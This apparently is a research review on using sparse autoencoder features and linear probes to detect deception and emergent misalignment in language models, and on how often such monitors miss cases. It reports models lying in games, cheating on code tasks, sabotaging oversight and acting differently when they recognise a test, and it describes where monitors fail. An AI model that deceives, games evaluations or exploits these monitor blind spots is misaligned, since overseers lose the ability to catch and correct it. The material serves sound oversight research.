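This is direct evidence against relying on the labels, but it is preliminary, as the authors say of all their findings. The paper gives no firing rates for these features, so it doesn't establish their recall. A small sample can be enough to reject a feature as an alarm. For example, if a feature doesn't fire in any of ten lies, its recall is below about 26 percent with 95 percent confidence. The paper says only "most" and doesn't give the total, so the same calculation isn't possible here. The last of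 the four labels also has little to do with a party game, so it is unsurprising that its feature didn't fire.

The study doesn't show that the secrecy feature detects lying, because the game involves hidden roles whether or not anyone lies, and the study doesn't compare lying players with honest ones. A better test would have the model say "I am a Liberal" in two games that differ only in its assigned role, so that the sentence is true in one and false in the other. A feature that tracks lying should fire only when the sentence is false.

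#### Steering features in Llama

The researchers next tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B with an SAE from Goodfire. Using the Snails and Slugs version, they adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features, many labelled as deception or lying, on a scale from −1 (completely suppressed) to +1 (maximized). Llama still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Suppressing a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so steering worked for at least some topics.

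An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but also made the output largely incoherent. Maximizing a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Maximizing "People falling for deception or trickery" made Llama lie on prompts where it had not lied before. The last result suggests at least one deception feature can influence lying, although its label refers to the victims of deception.

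A feature that fails to steer a behaviour may still detect it. For example, a feature may fire on every lie without causing any of them because it responds to a decision made in earlier layers. Suppressing it wouldn't stop the lie, but an alarm based on it would still work. Or the feature may already be at zero during the lie, so suppressing it changes nothing. The study checked for inactive features in Gemma but tested steering in Llama, so it doesn't show which explanation applies.

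#### Insider trading without labels

The last experiment used 149 prompts built from Scheurer and colleagues' material, in which a model acting as a stockbroker can trade on inside information. The team sorted the responses of a compressed Llama 70B into those that made the trade, those that found a trade but didn't make it, and refusals. Most were refusals. They compared average SAE features between the trading responses and the refusals, and plotted the activations with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a two-dimensional map. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters with both SAEs, one for an 8B Llama and one for the 70B model.

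DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabelled features carry a signal that the labelled ones lack. The experiment supports less than that, for several reasons:

- The groups differ in whether the model traded, not in whether it lied. A broker who openly makes an illegal trade is not deceiving anyone.
- The features that best separated the groups in the 8B dictionary did have labels: "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation", "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order naturally contains quantities and trading code, so the separation may reflect its subject and format.
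- The team chose the most discriminating of about 65,000 features on the same 149 prompts that they used to display the separation. Even if the groups did not differ at all, about 650 features would pass a test with a 1 percent chance of a false positive.
- A t-SNE plot shows clusters but gives no miss rate, and the study reports no test on new prompts.

Together, the experiments give good reason to distrust a deception label that nobody has tested on lies. They don't show how often such labels fail, or that a whole feature code can detect lying.

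### OpenAI's persona feature

A feature is more likely to track a behaviour if researchers first select it for its link to that behaviour and then label it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took this approach in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance. The resulting models also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, for example suggesting a bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour beyond a narrow task "emergent misalignment".

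To find the features involved, the team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before any chat training:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test questions and measured how much each feature's average activation rose.
2. They took the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. They steered the original model with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.
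4. They read the passages that activated the ten features most strongly and interpreted them.

The strongest feature was feature 10, labelled "toxic persona". On web text it fires most on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as wartime airmen joking about their attacks. On chat logs it fires on prompts that ask the model to play a character without ethics. Someone searching the labels for "dangerous car advice" would have missed it.

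The rise in this feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. That result is partly circular, because the team had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models. But the comparison also included models trained on subtler bad advice and on insecure code, and the researchers found the same features when they started from a single misaligned model.

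The feature's activation also gave early warning of misalignment, rising substantially when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the test questions still showed no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The team also trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tasks. The cheating model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but the persona feature was more active, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

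Wang and colleagues' measure is an average over all the tokens of many conversations, compared with the same average for the original model. They did not count misses on individual responses. If the average rises by 0.2, every response may have risen by 0.2, or one in ten may have risen by 2, and those may not be the harmful ones. A developer can use the measure to detect that a round of training has changed the model, but it doesn't establish that an alarm would catch a particular harmful answer.

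An appendix describes a possible miss at the level of whole models. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers and code written by people, some models had moderate to high misalignment scores, but the persona feature's activation stayed low. The researchers argue that this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, because the scores rose together with incoherence, and misalignment was below 1 percent among models that stayed coherent. That defence is reasonable if the feature is meant to detect only emergent misalignment, but these models show that it can miss an increase in harmful answers if it is used to monitor for them in general.

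The team also found a feature whose top examples are conversations in which one character deceives another. Steering GPT-4o towards it made the model more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, so a feature that fires on text about deception can also influence the model's own deception. However, the researchers picked this feature from those that became more active in the cheating model, and steering doesn't show how reliably it fires when the model deceives on its own.

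Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later extended the result to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, comparing SAE features before and after misalignment training. Features related to deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak characters became more active. Steering single features produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to their normal rates. The team searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which supports the idea that models reuse what they learn from fiction in their own conduct. These results are evidence about causes and steering, but they do not show how many harmful responses an alarm based on these features would miss.

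Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew the behaviour, could produce it at will and could compare models before and after a short round of training. An unknown behaviour that develops during months of training would be much harder to trace to a feature.

### Features in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reports similar methods in the system cards it publishes with its models. The white-box part of the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers how the model's internal representations changed during training. Selecting representations by how much they change resembles OpenAI's approach and doesn't depend on a label being right.

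The card also describes experiments in which Anthropic inhibited representations of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. The experiments used honeypot scenarios, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and longer audits. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, inhibiting that recognition could reveal worse behaviour. Such an experiment can show that a representation affects behaviour, but not how often the model recognizes a test while the representation is inactive.

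For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*. Feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To find the features that mattered for a given output, the team used gradient attribution. In its usual form, this multiplies a feature's activation by the sensitivity of the output to that feature:

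$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \times \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's activation and $y$ is a measure of the output, such as the score of the next token. The product estimates how much the output would change without the feature.

Attribution is a better basis for an explanation than a label alone because it ties the feature to what the model did. But if $f_i$ is zero, its attribution is also zero, so the method can select only features that fired. It can't reveal that a deception feature failed to fire when it should have. The large-scale monitoring described earlier chose its features by concept instead, but it examined only transcripts those features had flagged, so it didn't count misses either.

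Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic also searched the model's activations for evaluation awareness that the model had not put into words, and studied whether suppressing it changed behaviour. Success at finding a representation doesn't guarantee success at suppressing it, or vice versa.

### Reading and steering

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, separates two claims that a feature's label tends to combine. A feature is valid for reading if it responds when the concept is present, which a monitor requires, and valid for steering if forcing it on produces the concept in the output. Bal tested each claim separately in an artificial model where every concept was known.

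The model compresses 32 concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each, a good one with a budget of 4 active features and a poorer one with a budget of 13. He matched each concept to the feature with the closest direction, ignoring its sign, and counted a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.90. Each matched feature then went through three tests:

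- **Firing.** Present the concept alone, 500 times, and count how often the feature fires.
- **Ablation.** With the concept present, set the feature to zero and measure how much the concept's output falls.
- **Steering.** With the concept absent, force the feature on and measure how much the concept's output rises.

For ablation and steering, the score is a ratio:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{change in the concept's output}}{\text{average size of the change in the other outputs}}$$

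A specificity of 1 means that the intervention affects the other concepts as much as the intended one.

In the good SAE, all 22 concepts had a matching feature, but two of those features never fired for their concept, despite cosine similarities above 0.999. In the poorer SAE, 18 concepts had a match, and three of the matching features never fired. Bal's abstract gives a figure of up to 77 percent for matched features that never fire, but this is 17 of all 22 pairs in an earlier run. It includes pairs below the 0.90 threshold, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as above it. The re-run's figure of 3 out of 18, or 17 percent, is fairer because it counts only features that met the threshold.

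The two failures in the good SAE came from concepts that point in opposite directions along the same line. Dense features usually cover such a line with a pair of features that point in opposite directions, but this SAE had learned only one feature for each line, and that feature stays at zero when the opposite concept is present. A developer can still produce the opposite concept by adding a negative multiple of the feature's direction to the activation.

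One feature in the good SAE fired every time for one concept, with an ablation specificity of 535, and never for the opposite concept. Yet steering along its direction with a negative sign produced the opposite concept with a specificity of 310. Across the two SAEs, Bal found five such cases, with steering specificities from 143 to 310 and ablation effects of exactly zero. An alarm based on any of these features would miss every instance of the concept that steering produced, although a steering experiment would make the feature look like an excellent detector.

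In all five cases, the feature steers the concept in its label but doesn't detect it. Bal's audit provides no example of the reverse, a feature that detects a concept but can't steer it, though this is one possible explanation of the Llama results in the Secret Agenda study. There is some evidence from a real model that detection and steering are separate properties. In Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between how well one set of labels predicted where features fired and how well another set predicted the effects of steering them. One feature made the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple pattern.

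Bal also tested a public SAE for GPT-2 Small on 83 concepts, from beekeeping to law, with eight positive and eight negative prompts for each. He estimated each concept's direction from the prompts and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched features (14 percent) never fired for its concept. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to 58 percent. One feature was the closest to eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, which is another reason not to choose a feature by similarity alone.

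The audit shows that a feature can be valid for steering but useless for reading. It used a toy model, so it doesn't establish how common this is in large language models. Its reading tests also present concepts one at a time, so they don't measure how often the feature fires when its concept is absent and others are present. To use the feature as an alarm, a safety team would have to measure both recall and false alarms on realistic text.

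Bal advises developers to validate each feature for its intended use, and never to trigger or withhold an automated action based on a feature's activation alone. He would use features only to flag cases for closer review, alongside output filters. He also advises revalidating features whenever the SAE is retrained, and tying each SAE to the exact model version on which it was validated.

In Bal's own experiments, the earlier validation did not carry over to a re-run. At the same nominal settings, the poorer SAE matched only about a tenth of the 22 concepts in the first experiments but 18 of them in the re-run. Bal attributes the changes between runs to small differences in the computer's arithmetic, which led training to produce different weights, though a change this large may also have other causes.

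A feature may still work after the language model changes. OpenAI's persona feature came from an SAE trained on the base model and still worked on many fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, though Wang and colleagues warn that longer training might require other tools. Retraining the SAE is more disruptive because the new dictionary may have no close counterpart of the deception feature. Cho and colleagues found no close counterpart for most features of their Llama dictionaries. The team would have to find the feature again before repeating the tests.

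## How feature monitors perform in detection tests

A classifier on SAE features and a linear probe on raw activations can learn from the same labelled examples, so researchers who test feature monitors usually train both and compare their mistakes.

### What the tests compare

A linear probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, and a linear classifier on SAE features scores it by a weighted sum of the feature strengths:

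$$s_{\text{probe}}(x) = w \cdot x + b, \qquad s_{\text{SAE}}(x) = v \cdot f(x) + c$$

In a fair test, both methods use the same layer and the same tokens, and researchers adjust settings only on data they exclude from the final test. They score the methods on new examples from the same source as the training data, and separately on examples of a different kind, such as a new jailbreak or another language. The usual score is AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

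The argument against features is that the encoder discards information. The probe's weighted sum splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

The SAE builds $\hat{x}$ from its features, so $w \cdot \hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of feature strengths plus a constant, which a feature classifier can reproduce. The classifier has no access to the reconstruction error's contribution, $w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$. If that contribution helps separate deceptive replies from honest ones, the classifier will make more mistakes unless it can compensate with other features.

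The argument for using features is that a classifier limited to twenty of them is less able to pick up accidental differences between training examples, such as length, than a probe with thousands of adjustable weights. A person can also read the twenty labels and remove a feature that responds to question marks.

Some evidence suggests that selecting readable directions helps. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. These probes had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The researchers then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. A language model read the examples at both extremes of each component and rated how well the contrast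 would carry over to other settings. Probes restricted to the 19 top-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging. This result supports the reasoning behind feature classifiers, but it came from principal components, which take little work to compute, so the benefit doesn't require a feature dictionary.

### New kinds of input

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected features to do best on unfamiliar inputs. In 2025 they tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They counted a harmful prompt as harmful even if it was wrapped in a jailbreak that would succeed. To make the task harder, they put harmful-looking text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count the words in the text.

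The training set contained 4,046 prompts. Another 1,014 prompts were of the same kinds, and 3,850 came from other collections and included jailbreaks and innocent disguises absent from the training set. The linear probe was almost perfect throughout, with an AUROC of about 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt.

No single feature could separate even the training prompts well. Classifiers with about 20 features fitted the training prompts and did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompts, but clearly worse on new kinds. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

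They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, which directly tests premise 1 for one behaviour. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes on the raw activations on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on new kinds of prompt. On the new kinds, a probe on the raw activations ranked a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one about one time in a thousand, while a probe on the reconstructions did so about one time in twenty. The reconstructions had lost information that mattered for recognizing harmful intent. A test on familiar prompts would hardly have revealed this, presumably because those prompts contained enough other cues.

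The SAEs came from Google's original Gemma Scope collection and had not been trained on conversations written by the chat model. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed about half the gap between feature classifiers and linear probes. The loss for probes on reconstructions shrank much less, from 0.048 to 0.039. Fine-tuning probably helped mainly by producing features that matched harmful intent more closely. Training SAEs from scratch on chat data did no better, and neither did adding the harmful and harmless prompts to the fine-tuning data.

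Smith and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the directions that make it up. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues as clearly as real ones, in which case limiting the number of features would not exclude them.

The team had used SAE features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data, so this aspect of the design favoured it.

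Results were less one-sided for answerability, which is whether a question can be answered from what the model has been told or knows. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, to select single features from 131,000-feature SAEs for a chat version of Gemma 2. On other SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80 percent accurate and a linear probe was about 90 percent accurate. Because the comparison used single features, it doesn't measure how well a classifier using all of an SAE's features could do.

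On other collections, the ranking depended on the material:

- Given equations with an undefined variable, several features and the probe all did well at layer 31.
- On questions about the ages of famous and unknown people, a few features did fairly well and the probe did badly.
- On SQuAD-style questions from another source, a few features matched the probe.
- On yes-or-no questions, the features selected with SQuAD did badly.

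At layer 20, the dictionary contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had selected others. Combining more features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not improve on the best single feature elsewhere. A developer with examples of only one kind can therefore miss a useful feature already in the dictionary.

Goodfire reports a clear advantage for features in its test for Rakuten. It trained its personal-data detectors on messages written by a language model, to protect users' privacy, and tested them on real messages. The SAE classifier found more of the personal data in the real messages than classifiers on raw activations did, and its recall fell less from synthetic to real text. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

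The comparison also included DeBERTa, a small language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task. It matched the SAE classifier at marking items with exactly the right boundaries and beat it at marking items at least in part. Goodfire also reported an F1 of 96 percent, against 51 percent when the team asked the same Llama model to find personal data. That gap shows the value of reading activations, with or without SAEs.

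Goodfire suggests four reasons why its result differs from the earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. Its SAE had eight times as many features as the activation has entries, compared with 32 times in most earlier work, so it may have split concepts less finely. The task was to classify single tokens rather than whole prompts. And many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. The last reason has some support, because the SAE classifier had no advantage on English-only synthetic data.

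The concept being detected probably matters too. Telephone numbers are frequent and well defined, so an SAE is likely to learn features for them. Harmful intent, which is more relevant to a safety monitor, depends on what the user wants to do with the answer. Smith and colleagues note the same pattern in other work, where features did best on simple tasks for which the dictionary had one highly relevant feature.

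*Stop Probing, Start Coding* reports that both methods can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A probe can fail this way with the three concept directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose it is trained to detect concept 1, with concepts 1 and 2 together as positive examples and concepts 2 and 3 together as negative ones. A probe whose weights are the difference between the positive and negative activations scores them 1.5 and −1.5, so the threshold is 0. A new input with concepts 1 and 3 together scores exactly 0, so the probe can't classify it, even though concept 1 is present at full strength.

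### Scarce or unreliable labels

There are few verified cases of real misconduct, so a method that learns from little data would be valuable even if it did slightly worse when data was plentiful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders offer this advantage on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another.

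For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the text and took the activation at the last token. They trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including a linear probe and a small neural network. For the SAE classifiers, they used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features, and selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples.

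Taking the best of many classifiers on the test data would favour whichever side had more attempts. The researchers instead imitated a developer with a toolkit:

1. Choose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data, from the raw-activation classifiers only.
2. Measure that method's AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add the SAE classifiers to the toolkit and repeat both steps.

The change in test score when SAE classifiers are added as an option measures how much they help the developer. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding an option can lower the score because a method that does well on the validation data by chance can replace a better one.

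The researchers then reduced the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent. The larger toolkit did not meaningfully improve results at any setting. They also mislabelled up to half the training examples. Because mislabelled validation data are a poor guide for choosing between methods, they compared a linear probe directly with one SAE classifier, which again showed no advantage. Results on Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the main ones.

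Kantamneni and colleagues tested classifiers on eight tasks where the inputs differed in kind from the training data, for example because the text had been translated or historical figures had been replaced with cartoon characters. The SAE classifier often did worse than the linear probe. To find out why, they had a language model rank eight features by the relevance of their labels on three of these tasks, then removed the least relevant. Keeping only the top feature raised AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but they conclude that all eight were needed on the third. Removing features based on their labels therefore helped in some cases, but not enough to change the overall result.

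In a post about the study, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels add that newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better but brought no statistically significant improvement on these tasks. They say that several promising results for SAEs disappeared when they found a stronger baseline. Linear probes also beat the best SAE features on SynthSAEBench's synthetic data.

A linear probe may also need fewer examples of misconduct than developers fear. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on 1 to 150 positive examples. They compared using an equal number of negative examples with adding hundreds of extra negatives, since ordinary behaviour is easy to collect. The two tasks were detecting spam with Gemma 2 9B and detecting dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B when a prompt pressured it to contradict what it had said earlier.

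With 1 to 10 positive examples, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best methods by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. On spam, adding one synthetic example per real example helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, but adding ten or twenty per real example made results worse. The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the model that wrote the synthetic examples.

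These results weaken the case for feature alarms that need no labelled examples. If a handful of verified lies is enough to train a useful probe, a team loses little by collecting them. But Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern model. The extra negatives for spam also slightly lowered recall on text messages when the training examples were e-mails.

### Reading more than the last token

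Many of these comparisons use only the last token of a text, although evidence of misconduct may appear much earlier. One remedy is to train the classifier on each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. This suits features well because most are zero on most tokens, so a single strong activation stands out.

With this change, SAE classifiers beat last-token probes on 19.6 percent of Kantamneni and Engels's datasets, up from 2.2 percent. Attention probes also read the whole text, but they use raw activations and learn how much weight to give each token. SAE classifiers beat these probes on only 8.7 percent of the datasets, so much of the improvement had come from reading more tokens.

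The same issue affects a positive result on a much larger model. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens and then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversation. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Classifiers that used the maximum strength of about 1,000 features did better than probes on raw activations.

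This shows that a large, well-trained SAE can support a better classifier than a simple probe. It doesn't conflict with Kantamneni and Engels's finding, because Tillman and Mossing's raw-activation probes were linear classifiers trained on the last token's activations or on maxima of the raw entries. An attention probe might have closed the gap. If the developer can run extra computation on every text, Tillman and Mossing instead recommend asking the model whether the text contains, say, harassment, and training a probe on its activations just before it answers.

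Another test used the features' measurements from before the activation rule sets most of them to zero. With maxima over the text, this did no better than using the ordinary feature strengths. A feature that falls just short of the cutoff on one token may well exceed it on another, so taking maxima could already recover much of what the cutoff removes.

Probes on raw activations have improved since these comparisons. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses activations from six layers spread from 30 to 90 percent of the model's depth. Its simplest design trains one linear probe per layer and averages their scores. A more flexible design learns from how activations vary together across the tokens of the last exchange. An SAE classifier that beats a single-layer linear probe has therefore not beaten the best method available.

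### Tests on lies

Features might have their largest advantage in detecting deception, where surface cues are least reliable. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this in *Beyond Liars' Bench* on Gemma 2 27B, using an SAE with 131,072 features at layer 31. They trained classifiers on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The table compares logistic regression on raw activations and on SAE features.

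| Kind of lie | AUROC, raw | AUROC, features | Recall, raw | Recall, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 93% | 86% |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 22% | 11% |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.48 | 0.48 | 32% | 29% |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 32% | 13% |

The feature classifier had lower recall on every kind of lie. Moustafa and colleagues used a fixed threshold and did not report false-alarm rates, so some of the difference may come from the feature classifier raising fewer alarms overall. The AUROC figures, which don't depend on a threshold, are close.

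The researchers conclude that the SAE preserves the signal for deception without making it clearer. Two detectors that both score near 0.5 can't establish that, because neither has found the signal. Their other test gives better evidence. They asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, filled in the answer "No", and trained a separate classifier for each kind of lie on the resulting activations. AUROC for the four rows of the table was 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 with raw activations, and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 with SAE features. The SAE therefore lost little of the signal when the classifiers had training examples of the right kind.

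Both methods had an AUROC well below 0.5 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge, which means they ranked these lies as more honest than true statements. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that, inside the model, such a denial looks like the reverse of an ordinary fabrication. If so, the problem is the choice of training examples, and no dictionary could correct it.

Results for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users against the evidence, are also mixed. In one set-up in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), a probe on raw activations was 100 percent accurate and an SAE classifier was 93 to 100 percent accurate. In another, the probe reached about 60 percent and the SAE classifier 80 percent, both on familiar kinds of input.

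A probe that detects lies may not be relying on the features that cause them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They listed the SAE features whose directions best matched an existing truth probe, and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Of the top 100 on each list, only 12 appeared on both. Removing 16 features on both lists changed 13 percent of the answers, while removing 16 that only the probe relied on changed 6 percent and removing 16 random ones changed 1 percent. There is less reason to expect a probe to keep working in new circumstances if it depends on features with little influence on the answer. The probe made the detections in this study, and the SAE was useful for examining the probe.

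None of these comparisons uses the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries or a frontier model released in 2026, so the results for Gemma 2 and GPT-4o may not hold for them.

### Behaviour that nobody has labelled

All these tests start with a known behaviour and labelled examples of it. In that situation, a developer should normally try a probe before training an SAE. A team that doesn't yet know what behaviour to look for can't train a probe, and these tests don't measure how useful features are for finding that behaviour. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use SAEs to discover unknown concepts, and it attributes the negative results to tasks in which the concept is known beforehand.

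Smith and colleagues at DeepMind used features to help clean their dataset of harmful and harmless prompts. They sorted the features by how strongly average activation differed between the two groups and inspected the top ones. One seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while some harmless ones contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions. The team is not sure it would have noticed this with linear probes alone.

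Kantamneni and colleagues found similar problems. They used one feature to find ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as correct. With other features, they found that machine-written passages ended with a full stop more often than human-written ones in a dataset meant for telling the two apart.

Kantamneni and Engels later found the same faults without an SAE, for example by measuring which tokens in ordinary text most strongly activated a linear probe. But the SAE features made the patterns obvious sooner, and they think the simpler method would fail if the accidental cue were only the second or third most important. The probe method also requires labels to train the probe, while a feature list needs only two sets of text to compare.

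Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, made the same distinction after his team at Google DeepMind had spent most of 2024 on SAEs. He called them "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but said that simpler methods beat them when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. OpenAI's discovery of the persona feature and the episodes Anthropic found through feature monitoring support his first claim on much larger models.

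This evidence is weaker than the evidence on detection because it consists mostly of successes, and nobody knows how many problems the same searches missed. A proper test would plant several faults in a model, give one team an SAE and another transcripts and probes, allow both the same amount of time, and count the faults each found.

The two uses can also follow one another. A feature reveals an unexpected behaviour, reviewers confirm some cases, and the team trains a probe on them. But the probe may miss the same cases the feature misses. If the feature fires only on lies about test results, every confirmed case will be a lie about test results, and the probe may not detect other lies. The team therefore needs some cases from another source, such as user complaints or a random sample of transcripts.

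### How many cases a low miss rate requires

Whichever method a team chooses, it has to measure the misses. Suppose the monitor's true miss rate is $p$ and the team tests it on $n$ independent cases of the behaviour. The probability that it catches all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result at least 5 percent of the time:

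$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A team therefore needs about 300 cases without a miss to claim a miss rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 to claim one below 0.1 percent. If the monitor misses one case out of $n$, the upper bound on the miss rate rises to about $4.7/n$, which is 1.6 percent for 300 cases. Tillman and Mossing's test set contained 149 harassing passages, too few to establish a miss rate below 2 percent even if the monitor had caught them all.

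The team has to set the alarm threshold before the test, and the cases have to be independent. Thirty paraphrases of each of ten lies make 300 texts, but if the monitor catches either all versions of a lie or none, the test has only ten independent results. With $n = 10$, the bound is 26 percent.

Natural cases are hard to collect in such numbers. If a model deceives users in one reply out of 10,000, reviewers would have to read about three million replies to find 300 deceptive ones. The monitor's misses are all among the unflagged replies, and a sample of those may be too small to reveal them. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged replies and find no deception, up to one in 1,000 could still be deceptive. That is ten times the model's overall deception rate, so the monitor could still be missing every case.

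Researchers therefore induce the behaviour deliberately, by instructing a model to lie or fine-tuning it to keep a secret. The benchmark in the second row of the table, for example, uses a model fine-tuned to keep the user's gender secret. Researchers can then check each reply against what they told or taught the model, and can easily produce hundreds of cases.

Planted cases may be easier to detect than natural ones. When a model is told to deceive, its activations contain the instruction as well as the deception, and a monitor may respond to the instruction. Fine-tuning on one narrow secret may create an unusually distinct signal. A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Nanda recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misconduct in Anthropic's evaluations because it had recognized them as tests. Tyagi and Heimersheim are most concerned about models that misbehave only rarely,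 or only when they expect not to be caught, and planted cases represent such behaviour least well.

Detection rates can also differ greatly between kinds of lie. Moustafa and colleagues tested a linear probe on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. At the deeper of two layers, it caught 99 percent of the lies in which the model made false claims about itself, but almost none of those in which it denied having hazardous knowledge. Testing only the first kind would have shown a miss rate of 1 percent and left the failure on the second undetected.

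The bound of $3/n$ applies only to cases like those in the test. A team that wants a 1 percent bound for each of five kinds of deception needs about 300 cases of each kind, or 1,500 in total, and those cases give no bound for any other kind. A bound can also go out of date if users try to avoid the monitor's alarms or if training rewards the model for not setting them off.
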